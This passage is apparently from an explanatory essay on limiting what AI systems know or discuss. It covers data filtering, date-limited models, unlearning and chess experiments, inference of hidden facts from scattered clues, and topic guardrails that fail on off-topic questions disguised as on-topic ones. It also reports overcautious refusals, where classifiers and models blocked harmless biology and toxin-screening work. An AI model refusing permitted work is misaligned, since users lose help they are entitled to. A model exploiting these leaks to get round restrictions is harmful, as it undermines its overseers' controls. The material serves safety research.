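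It is less clear how much such mistakes matter. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and found that, when errors were few, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. Yet their best classifier disagreed with about 11% of the labels it was trained to reproduce, and filtering with it still brought the exam scores down to chance. They found that a poor classifier can also work if the developer sets it to remove anything doubtful and trains a larger model, which can learn the retained subjects from less text.

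Researchers disagree about whether this will hold for much larger models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they tested only models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of documents that a filter misses, larger models will need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford also accept that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that filtering leaves behind.

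### Nothing after 1913

Some researchers have trained models only on text from before a certain date, a boundary that needs no judgement about subjects. Economists use such models to test forecasts, because an ordinary model's training data may include the outcomes. Historians use them to study how people wrote and thought.

A date is about as clear as a boundary can be. Text written before 1914 is also closer to a closed domain than chemistry is, since people in 1913 could understand their newspapers without knowing what would happen the next year.

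*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models limited to text from before 1918 and lists several other families of date-limited models. ChronoGPT has a separate model for each year from 1999 to 2024, and the Ranke-4B models have various cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes GPT-1914, trained on books published between 1880 and 1914, and calls such training the only method "guaranteed to be free of anachronism". Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters, on English text from 1700 to 1913, mostly from scanned library books. The scans included ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and donor notes that libraries had added later, the court records contained credits to their modern editors, and computer processing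 had left web addresses in the text. The team wrote rules to delete this material but concedes that removing every trace remains difficult.

An earlier model, limited to London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". Another, with a cutoff of 1930, correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936. Luo and colleagues treat this as a leak, and it probably was, although Roosevelt was already governor of New York in 1930 and wouldn't have been an absurd guess.

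Dates can also be wrong. If a library catalogues a reprint under the year of the first edition, an introduction from the 1950s can enter the collection with a Victorian novel. Even for recent models, the official cutoff may be a poor guide to what their training data contains. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) examined OLMo 2, an open model with a documented training cutoff of December 2023. In the part of the training data that the researchers could search, documents from the committee that sets American interest rates stopped in November 2022.

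A date-limited model can pick up knowledge from after its cutoff when its developers teach it to answer questions, because modern people or language models normally write the examples. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from old documents. Every word of an answer had to come from the source passage or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote the first thousand questions, and people checked them for knowledge the date-limited model shouldn't have.

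To test whether the boundary held, the researchers gave several models descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, each with its year. They measured surprise in bits per byte, a model's total loss on a description divided by its length. The date-limited models had higher surprise on events after their cutoffs, while a modern Llama model's surprise changed comparatively little across the whole period. So most later knowledge stayed out, though a model might still infer some of it from earlier text.

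The exclusion made TypewriterLM worse at answering easy school science questions. It answered 43% correctly, compared with 51% for GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model about a fifth of its size. Some of that gap must come from missing science, and some from questions written in a style of English that TypewriterLM had never seen.

### Rare subjects and common ones

A developer who has to choose between missing some of a subject and removing too much can usually afford to remove too much if the subject is rare. Suppose the subject makes up a share *s* of the text. A filter then removes

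*s* × recall / precision

of the whole collection. With the keyword list's 98% recall and 44% precision, this is about 2.2 times the subject's own share. Removing a subject that makes up 3% of the text would cost 7% of it, which most developers could spare. Removing one that makes up 30% would cost 67%. This exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a filter's precision tends to improve when there is more of the subject to find, but the cost still rises quickly.

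Biological weapons are a rare subject and medicine is fairly common, but human psychology, which the designers of STEM AI most want to keep out, appears in nearly every novel and news report. Token filtering would help less with psychology than it did with medicine, because it isn't obvious which words in a novel are about psychology.

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may work for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers have had mixed results when filtering out toxic text to make models less toxic. An understanding of people is probably more like toxicity than virology in this respect.

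## Can excluded knowledge be worked out from what remains?

Even if a filter removed every passage about a subject, some of the information in those passages might still be deducible from the remaining text.

Arithmetic is an extreme case. Yudkowsky's mathematician, who must never learn whether 333 is prime (divisible only by 1 and itself), would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111 and adding up the digits of 333, but could still find out by adding 111 + 111 + 111 or counting up in threes from 300. The mathematician could also find out without looking for a factor. By a theorem of Fermat's, if 333 were prime, dividing 2³³² by 333 would leave a remainder of 1, but it leaves 256.

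The mathematician needs all these rules for other numbers. Any rules good enough for adding and multiplying whole numbers imply that 333 isn't prime, so hiding the fact completely means making the mathematician bad at arithmetic.

A fact can follow from what someone knows even if they can't work it out. For example, the factors of a well-chosen number with thousands of digits follow from the rules of arithmetic, but nobody has a practical way to find them on today's computers. An exclusion might therefore hold because the excluded facts are too hard to infer, though a more capable system could still infer them.

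### Forgetting a word

Logicians have an exact procedure, called forgetting, for removing a term from a body of knowledge. Jung, Koopmann and Knorr (2025), in *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation*, explain that the aim is to drop the term while preserving as much other information as possible. The new statements must follow from the old ones, leave out the term, and imply every consequence of the old statements that doesn't contain it.

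For statements built from "and", "or", "not" and "implies", there is a simple recipe. *Variable Forgetting in Reasoning about Knowledge* (2014) traces the idea back to George Boole in 1854. To forget *p* in a statement φ, one writes φ with *p* replaced by "true", writes it again with *p* replaced by "false", and joins the two:

φ(*p* = true) or φ(*p* = false)

Suppose a hospital has two rules about each patient, "virus implies contagious" and "contagious implies isolate". Forgetting "contagious" goes like this:

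| "Contagious" becomes | Virus implies contagious | Contagious implies isolate | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Automatically true | Isolate | Isolate |
| False | No virus | Automatically true | No virus |

Joining the last column gives "isolate, or no virus", which is another way to write "virus implies isolate".

The rules no longer mention contagion, but they still require staff to isolate anyone with a virus. Forgetting is meant to have this result. Jung and colleagues suggest using it to publish a collection of knowledge without disclosing anything about certain private terms, while giving readers everything else. A developer who wants an AI system to lose the practical benefit of knowing about contagion would have to delete "virus implies isolate" as well.

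The recipe always works for statements this simple. *On Forgetting in Tractable Propositional Fragments* (2015) notes that it doesn't always work in first-order logic, which can also express "every", "some" and relations between things. There may be no first-order statement that captures exactly what should remain.

### When the other terms fix a concept

The Dutch logician Evert Beth proved a theorem in the 1950s about when a term is dispensable. In plain words, if a first-order theory fixes a concept through its other terms, then the concept can be defined in those terms. Van Benthem (2026), in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy*, gives the exact version. A theory fixes a concept *P* if any two situations that satisfy the theory, and agree on everything the other terms describe, also agree on *P*. Beth showed that there is then a formula φ, written only in the other terms, for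 which the theory implies

for every *x*, *P*(*x*) if and only if φ(*x*)

*Interpolation in First-Order Logic* (2025) illustrates this with height. Knowing who is taller than whom settles who is tallest, and "tallest" can be defined as "taller than everyone else." To show that a concept can't be defined from other terms, logicians use Padoa's method, in which they find two situations that agree on those terms but differ on the concept. For example, two villages could have residents of the same heights but differ in which one is oldest, so "oldest" can't be defined in terms of height. Beth's theorem guarantees that such a pair exists whenever a concept can't be defined from the other terms.

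Beth's theorem is about formal theories, so applying it to the training of AI systems is an extrapolation. Still, the theorem suggests why banning a concept may accomplish little. If the permitted terms determine the forbidden concept, they can also express it, so the ban removes only its name. "Prime" is a concept of this kind, because anyone who can multiply can ask whether a number is the product of two smaller ones. Suppose the hospital also isolates only contagious patients. "Isolated" and "contagious" then apply to the same people, so a system that has never seen the word "contagious" can use "isolated" instead.

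In other cases, developers can take some reassurance from Padoa's method. If two possible worlds share every permitted fact but differ on the forbidden one, reasoning from the permitted facts cannot settle the forbidden one. Drexler's dictionary example passes this test, because physics and mathematics would be the same whether the German word "Hund" meant a dog or a cat.

Real subjects meet Beth's condition only in part. Few exist as first-order theories, and van Benthem observes that what scientists can measure seldom fixes their theoretical terms. He also points out that a definition can be too unwieldy for people to use. Fodor's list of all the physical forms a monetary exchange can take would be such a definition.

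More often, the permitted facts make some answers more likely without determining which is correct. A fever and a stiff neck suggest meningitis but don't define it. Van Benthem asks whether there are softer versions of Beth's theorem that allow for exceptions or probabilities, but does not answer the question. Such a version would be more relevant to language models, which assign probabilities to words and can use evidence much weaker than a definition.

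### Removing a fact and its premises

A developer who wants to make a fact impossible to deduce has to remove some of the facts that imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, measured the side effects of doing this for an invented family of 100 people. They taught language models 400 family relationships and 300 other facts, such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others.

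One of the facts is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If a model loses this fact but still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Xavier is Camila's husband, anyone can put it back together. (In a real family Camila might be Wyatt's stepmother, so this would only be a good guess.)

Breaking every route by which a fact can be inferred is enough to hide it, and there is usually a choice of where to break the routes. For more than half of the facts, the team's search found between 6 and 17 different sets of deletions that would hide the fact without deleting anything unnecessary. But hiding a single fact could mean deleting more than ten facts.

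Wu and colleagues then tried four standard methods for removing knowledge from a trained model, on four different models. The goal was to remove at least 80% of one of these sets while keeping at least 80% of everything else. No method did so on average. The best result kept 77%, which is a large loss for hiding a single fact. The best method kept more than 80% of the birthplaces, jobs and other biographical facts in the larger models, but only about 60% of the family relationships, which were most closely related to the fact it was removing.

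*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) extends this work by searching a model for related facts that would let someone infer the removed one, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) extends it by working backwards from a fact to find the premises to remove. Both start from a named fact, so a developer who wants to exclude a whole subject would first have to list what it contains.

### Chess without check

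Keeping knowledge out of a model from the start might be easier than removing it afterwards. Marosi and Antal tested this by withholding the direct examples of a skill and measuring how much of the skill models learned anyway.

Chess models trained only on games without a check ranked the human player's reply to a check first among the legal replies in about two thirds of games, almost as often as models trained on ordinary games. Choosing at random would have matched the human's reply 29% of the time, and always preferring the most common move about 41%. So the models had learned a lot about which replies are good. But they often proposed illegal moves, as if the king were not in check, and gave only 45 to 52% of their probability to legal replies, compared with 85 to 91% for ordinary models.

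Some of this knowledge came from closely related positions, in which the king isn't in check but a player may not move a piece because that would expose the king to attack. In a separate experiment, Marosi and Antal stopped training models on these positions as well, and their estimate of what the rest of the data contributed to the skill fell by 63%. Leaving out random groups of positions instead reduced it by 33% or 19%. Excluding neighbouring material as well can therefore reduce leakage by inference, but it makes the system worse at the neighbouring subject.

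The check-free models' knowledge was also patchy. A player can't block a check from a knight, because knights jump over other pieces. After one model had trained on 3,072 replies to knight checks, the total probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in new knight-check positions, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

Some skills hardly leak. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in which a pair of matching digits marks where a ring of atoms closes. Marosi and Antal trained a model on such strings without rewarding it for predicting the closing digit. When a ring should have closed, the model usually added another atom, and it gave the correct digit a probability of 0.0004.

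### Why the gap widens as models improve

The researchers also trained chess models to predict only a share *f* of the moves made in reply to check. The games stayed complete, so the models' input still included every reply. The researchers then compared models that were equally good at the rest of chess.

They measured the skill by the odds of a legal reply, which is the probability a model gives to legal moves divided by the probability it gives to moves that leave the king under attack. Let *O*₁ be the odds for a model trained on all the replies and *O*₀ the odds for a model trained on none of them. Marosi and Antal derive the odds for a model trained on a share *f* as

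*O* = *f O*₁ + (1 − *f*) *O*₀

They call the contribution of the other training data "corpus support". Writing it as *t*, they measure it in units of what the skill's own examples add, so that *t*/(1 + *t*) = *O*₀/*O*₁. Dividing the equation by *O*₁ and taking the natural logarithm gives the change in log odds caused by withholding examples:

ln((*f* + *t*)/(1 + *t*))

As the models improved, *t* fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015. The table shows the formula's result for both values.

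| Share of examples kept | Weaker model, *t* = 0.15 | Stronger model, *t* = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | −4.2 |
| 10% | −1.5 | −2.2 |
| 30% | −0.9 | −1.2 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

At a single position, withholding every example divides the weaker model's odds by about 8 and the stronger model's by about 68. A score that pools all the positions shifts only about 55 to 67% as much, because the positions differ in difficulty and some answers are already close to certain.

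Corpus support fell even though the models without examples kept improving. Over roughly the same stretch of training, their odds rose by half, while the odds of the fully trained models rose fivefold. General progress made the direct examples more useful, so models without them fell further behind. This would explain why Rathi and Radford's medical filters were more effective in larger models.

The same filtering errors matter more as models improve. In the 10% row, where a tenth of the examples get through the filter, the weaker model recovers about a quarter of its loss in log odds, while the stronger model recovers nearly half.

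The formula predicted the partly trained chess models very closely without adjustment. It also did fairly well for country capitals in a 7-billion-parameter model. It was much less accurate for some skills involving molecules, nested brackets and the board game Othello until the researchers fitted extra numbers to the results, so it isn't a general law of withheld knowledge.

### Getting the skill back

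Marosi and Antal also resumed training with the withheld examples included, and found that stronger models needed less data to acquire the skill. This makes the widening gap less reassuring for a developer who filters data.

The most advanced checkpoint of each chess model needed at most 0.1 to 0.8% of the data that a model of the same size needed from scratch. Including the short warm-up before the examples returned raises this to between 3 and 7.5%. The molecule model also improved quickly, with its probability for the correct closing digit rising from 0.0004 to 0.36 after two updates.

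Models that already knew the rest of chess had a head start on the real rule, and this was mostly specific to real chess rather than a general ability to learn new tasks quickly. The researchers tested this with a control rule, which they made by scrambling the names of the correct chess moves in a fixed way. New models found the real and scrambled rules equally hard, but models that already knew the rest of chess needed between 2.4 and 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one.

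The saving didn't come entirely from knowledge of chess, though. One of the smaller models learned the real rule with about 0.8% of the data needed from scratch, and the scrambled rule with about 10%. General readiness to learn had therefore saved about nine tenths of the data, and what the model had learned about chess saved most of the rest.

The gap can be wide even when the model needs little data to recover the skill. A model that has learned how the pieces move and which squares they attack may still score badly at responding to check because it hasn't learned to apply that knowledge there. A few examples can then be enough to teach it. A low test score is therefore a poor guide to how securely a developer has excluded something. When Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models that scored near the bottom on a withheld skill, the scores correctly predicted which model would need less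 data to learn it only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

The pattern also held in two models with 7 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on web text without rewarding them for naming the capitals of countries. With further training from the last checkpoint, the models reached a set level of accuracy using 1.8% and 1.1% of the data an ordinary model needed. From a checkpoint less than halfway through, they needed 15% and 22%, and from the three earliest checkpoints they didn't reach that accuracy in the time allowed.

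A country's capital can't be deduced from the rules of grammar, but the models' training text still included the names of the capitals, and many other sentences connect Paris with France. When the researchers assigned the capitals to the wrong countries, one model needed 12 times as much data to learn these pairings as the correct ones when starting from its last checkpoint, but 1.3 times as much when starting from scratch.

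In the experiment closest to what a developer would do, Marosi and Antal filtered out 97% of the text about the programming language Rust. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered one. Once they restored the missing text, the model closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the Rust text an ordinary model had needed to reach the same accuracy. The figure rises to 28% if it includes the Rust text that had slipped through the filter earlier.

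It also got better at writing programs. At first, 18% of its Rust programs compiled (could be translated into a form a computer can run), compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. By the end of the extra training, the figures were 37% and 41%, but this took 13% as much text as the model's original training. A developer can prevent such retraining by keeping control of the model, but not after releasing it for anyone to download.

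Withholding examples still worked better than removing a skill afterwards. Chess models that had never trained on replies to check needed 5 to 20 times as much data to learn the skill as models that had learned it and then had it removed.

### Hints scattered through the training data

In all these experiments, a model fully acquired the skill only after someone supplied the missing examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could infer a hidden fact from indirect evidence alone. They imagined a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact but leaves hints in documents such as ordinary laboratory protocols.

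Researchers gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337", then trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these cities and others at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't just pick up the name of a nearby city. No single document showed that City 50337 was Paris, but distances to a few known places are enough to fix a location. Asked to name the hidden cities, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about their countries and typical foods, without writing out any reasoning.

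Other tasks required the models to combine many weak clues. In one, they saw only the results of individual coin tosses and had to work out how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 tosses to tell with reasonable confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4 from the probabilities the models assigned to the two answers.

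Results were much worse when the hidden pattern was more complicated. The training data also made the task easier than ordinary text would, because it contained thousands of clues to each answer and little else. Treutlein and colleagues considered the ability to infer such patterns unreliable, and thought the models of 2024 unlikely to use it in situations that mattered for safety. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task used to compare them.

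This experiment also differs from filtering out a subject because GPT-3.5 had already been trained on text about Paris, including its location and food, and only had to link the code name City 50337 to it. A model trained without any text about Paris could have inferred the city's location, but not what people eat there.

Models in later experiments made similar inferences about their own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to choose risky options could sometimes describe themselves as risky without having been trained to do so. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to behave more generally as though it came from that century. A domain boundary that admitted ornithology but excluded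 history would have let those bird names in.

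## Can a system with broad knowledge be made to answer on one subject only?

A developer who can't keep a subject out of a model may still be able to keep it out of the model's answers, which is what most businesses want. A bank's assistant needs to understand ordinary language as well as a general model does, but the bank doesn't want to pay for it to write poems.

An assistant restricted to one subject can err by answering an off-topic question or by refusing an on-topic one. Neither error rate is very informative alone, because an assistant that refuses every question never answers an off-topic one.

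The easiest method is to put the boundary in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Developers can also train the model to refuse off-topic requests, or add a classifier that checks the questions, the answers or both.

### Instructions and training

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) compared several of these methods. In one test, they wanted a 7-billion-parameter model to do six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles and continuing stories, and to refuse everything else. All their training examples of requests to refuse were maths and programming problems, but they also tested the model on other off-topic requests, such as biology questions and requests for recipes.

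| Method | Proper requests refused | Maths and programming answered | Other off-topic requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 10% | 30% | 58% |
| Training on example answers and refusals | 1% | 5% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| Probe | 19% | 0% | 9% |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that scrambles the model's internal representations when a request is off topic. In one example, a model restricted to judging the sentiment of texts was asked to write a letter to its younger self. It wrote the letter when restricted by instructions alone, but repeated "words TV" when trained with circuit breakers. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to determine whether to refuse a request.

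The model trained on example refusals refused nearly all maths requests but answered most other off-topic ones. Its developers wanted it to answer only on permitted subjects, but it seems to have learned to refuse only the kinds of request it had seen refused in training. More varied examples helped a good deal. Most methods could learn a boundary as fine as "summaries of news but no other summaries" if the training data included other kinds of summaries.

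*CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) covers whole conversations in which the user sometimes wanders off the subject. Its best model had not been trained on conversations about banking, but when tested on them it missed under 1% of the off-topic turns and mistook about 0.2% of the on-topic turns for off-topic ones. Software generated the test conversations, though, and real customers may wander less predictably.

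Some boundaries are too loosely defined for any of these methods to enforce. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), which trained a separate classifier for off-topic questions, notes that very open-ended instructions make it hard to say what "off-topic" means. If a shop tells its assistant to help customers with whatever they need, it's unclear what the assistant should refuse.

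### Off-topic questions that look on-topic

Newer models follow such instructions much better. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to turn each of 26 models into 21 assistants, with jobs such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. They asked each assistant questions that fell within its job, exam questions on unrelated subjects, and versions of those exam questions that looked like part of its job. The table gives some of the error rates in English.

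| Model | Proper questions refused | Plain off-topic questions answered | Off-topic questions that looked on-topic answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2% | 2.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 30.3% | 95.8% |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The two best already made few errors of any kind. GPT-4o mini refused most off-topic questions, but only by also refusing a third of the on-topic ones.

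Lei and colleagues also tried adding a reminder after each question to go back to the original instructions. This raised Llama's refusals of the misleading questions from 4% to 85%, while it refused hardly any more of the proper questions. But the same reminder raised the refusals of proper questions by Google's Gemma 3 (27B) from 26% to 63%. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about images, likewise found that instructions led to many wrong refusals in some subjects. Directly adjusting the models' internal activity led to fewer wrong refusals.

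These figures exclude the hardest questions, the ones that reasonable people would classify differently. For *OffTopicEval*, three people checked every question intended to be on-topic, and the team kept only those that all three considered on-topic.

*Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) tested systems that look up passages before answering, and measured the share of passages that came from the wrong collection. It was 63% and 56% for two neighbouring biomedical collections, but 1% for a financial one. Some of the misplaced biomedical passages may have been useful anyway, though that wouldn't help a developer who had to keep the two collections apart.

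Many real assistants have an easier job. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures, has a help desk that uses a language model to sort messages before answering them. According to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026), the help desk accepts greetings and questions about submitting structures, the archive's policies and the methods of structural biology. It rejects sales pitches, job applications and spam, which are easy to tell apart from questions about proteins.

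### A limit that holds for every prompt

A test shows only how an assistant handled the questions it included. *Lumos* (2025) describes statistical certification, in which developers draw prompts at random from a chosen distribution and calculate a range that probably contains the true success rate. The result applies to prompts from that distribution, but someone determined to get an off-topic answer won't choose prompts at random.

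The certificate that Emde and colleagues propose covers every possible prompt. It sets a limit ε such that, for every forbidden answer *y* and every prompt *x*,

*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ ε

where *M*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the system responds to *x* with exactly *y*.

To achieve this, they combine a large general model, *L*, with a small "guide" model, *G*, trained only on text from the domain:

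1. The large model proposes an answer *y*, which is *N* tokens long.
2. The system calculates *L*(*y* | *x*), the large model's probability of giving that answer to that prompt. It also calculates *G*(*y*), the guide's probability of producing the same answer without seeing the prompt.
3. If *L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*) is at most 2^(*kN*), the user gets the answer. The developer chooses *k*, and a smaller *k* is stricter.
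4. Otherwise the large model tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

An answer within the domain usually passes because the guide also gives it a fairly high probability. The guide gives an off-topic answer a tiny probability, which makes the ratio large.

The limit follows from step 3. Any answer that passes must satisfy *L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*), and an answer that fails never reaches the user. Each of the *T* attempts can add at most that much probability, so

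*M*(*y* | *x*) ≤ *T* · 2^(*kN*) · *G*(*y*)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so nothing a user types can raise the limit.

Suppose a medical assistant's large model gives each token of a ten-token answer a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token 0.05 if the answer is about medicine and 0.01 if it is about tax fraud. The developer allows one attempt and lets the ratio of the large model's probability to the guide's be up to 5 per token, or 5¹⁰ (about 10 million) for the whole answer. The medical answer passes with a ratio of 2¹⁰ (about a thousand), but the tax answer fails with a ratio of 10¹⁰. With another prompt, the large model might give the same tax answer a low enough probability to pass, but that probability could be at most 5¹⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³ (one in ten trillion).

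This limit applies to one exact wording, and there are an enormous number of ways to explain tax fraud. The limits for all off-topic answers of ten tokens add up to about 10 million times the guide's total chance of producing such an answer. The sum is therefore a useful limit only if the guide would go off topic far less than once in 10 million answers. Emde and colleagues consider the full sum impractical to calculate, partly because nobody can precisely describe the set of forbidden answers. Instead, they check the limit for each answer in a finite collection of off-topic answers.

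### What the guarantee costs

For their medical test, Emde and colleagues used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. They trained the guide on about 200,000 questions and answers from PubMedQA, a collection based on biomedical research. The off-topic answers came from a general reading test.

When used only as a detector, the comparison between the two models rejected 99% of off-topic answers and only 1% of on-topic ones. But to strictly guarantee that every off-topic answer in the collection had a probability below 10⁻⁵, the system had to reject 15% of on-topic answers. The team also measured how many PubMedQA questions the large model got right and the system would let it answer in full.

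| Limit on each off-topic answer | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

A service that handles ten requests a second would need a limit of about 10⁻⁹ to give any particular off-topic answer less than once a year, so the stricter limits in this table are the relevant ones for a busy service. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the wrong rejections at many settings, while raising the limit only fivefold.

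The guide can also approve a bad answer because it isn't given the question. "Once a year" is a sensible answer when someone asks a tax assistant how often a tax report is due, but the guide might also approve it when someone asks how often to shower.

A model trained on one subject is useful here as a guide, even if it would make a poor assistant, because a guide only has to recognise its subject. In a toy task of rearranging characters, a small specialist model produced valid results 60 to 67% of the time, compared with 91 to 93% for a general one.

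### The guide's training set as a definition

This system counts an answer as medical if a model trained on certain texts gives it a high enough probability, so in practice those texts take the place of an explicit definition of medicine.

The system did much worse on medical exam questions, scoring 14.1% with the limit at 10⁻¹⁰. Emde and colleagues attribute this to differences between the exam questions and the research questions in the guide's training set. The boundary evidently depended on the style of the text as well as its subject. They expect that training the guide on exam-style answers would help, which would in effect redraw the boundary.

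Someone still has to choose those texts, and the team's choices show how debatable this can be. Their medical exam included high-school chemistry and psychology. They removed articles on chloroplasts and *On the Origin of Species* from the off-topic collection to keep it off topic. They also removed ambiguous answers such as "10 million people every year", which could refer to a place or to the number of people with a disease. Like *OffTopicEval*, their test therefore left out many cases where the boundary is least clear.

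Their advice on what to forbid depends on purpose as much as on subject. They suggest asking whether anyone would want to extract a given answer and whether it could do harm. A medical assistant that repeats "The sky is blue" is off topic, but a developer can safely ignore this. Love poems are harmless too, but a developer might forbid them because they use computing power.

### Blocking biology

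The AI company Anthropic applied a much broader boundary when it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it feared that Fable 5 could help someone make a biological weapon. When a classifier detects a blocked subject, a less capable model answers instead. The company knew the block would frustrate many legitimate users, but thought that waiting for a better classifier would delay the release by weeks or months.

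seconds0, an independent tester, gave Fable 5 120 harmless exam questions that June, and the classifier blocked 43 of them. It blocked all 15 on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Fifteen questions per subject is too few to compare biology with virology, but the errors clearly weren't spread evenly.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new version passed about 85% fewer biology questions to the weaker model. People could now get help understanding symptoms or interpreting lab results. But the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development. Anthropic said biologists and chemists would have to keep using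 its less capable Opus models for now.

A classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher may be applying its rules correctly, so making it more accurate wouldn't solve the problem. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Narrower classifiers refuse far less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built to detect requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. These averages are weak evidence of how often specialists are refused, because most people never ask about anything near the boundary. If one request in a thousand came from a virologist, a classifier could refuse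 half of those and still refuse only 0.05% of the total.

Refusals can also hinder safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports on models asked to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 57 of 100 sequences standing in for toxins and 37 of 100 harmless ones, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none.

Anthropic now also restricts access by user. Its Life Sciences Verification Program offers looser biology safeguards to verified professionals, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model for cybersecurity and biology research that only vetted organisations can use. Checking that someone works at a vaccine laboratory is easier than working out from their question about a virus how they intend to use the answer.

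### What the model still knows

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, so Fable 5 still has the knowledge that its classifiers block. A company that wants to limit what most customers can do can therefore give trusted users fuller access without training another model.

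Restricting a general model's answers to one subject doesn't help with STEM AI or Drexler's knowledge metering, which require a system that lacks knowledge outside its subject. A general model restricted to chemistry questions still has knowledge about people. It could give an answer entirely about chemistry but worded to win the reader's trust, and a filter that checks only the subject would let it through.
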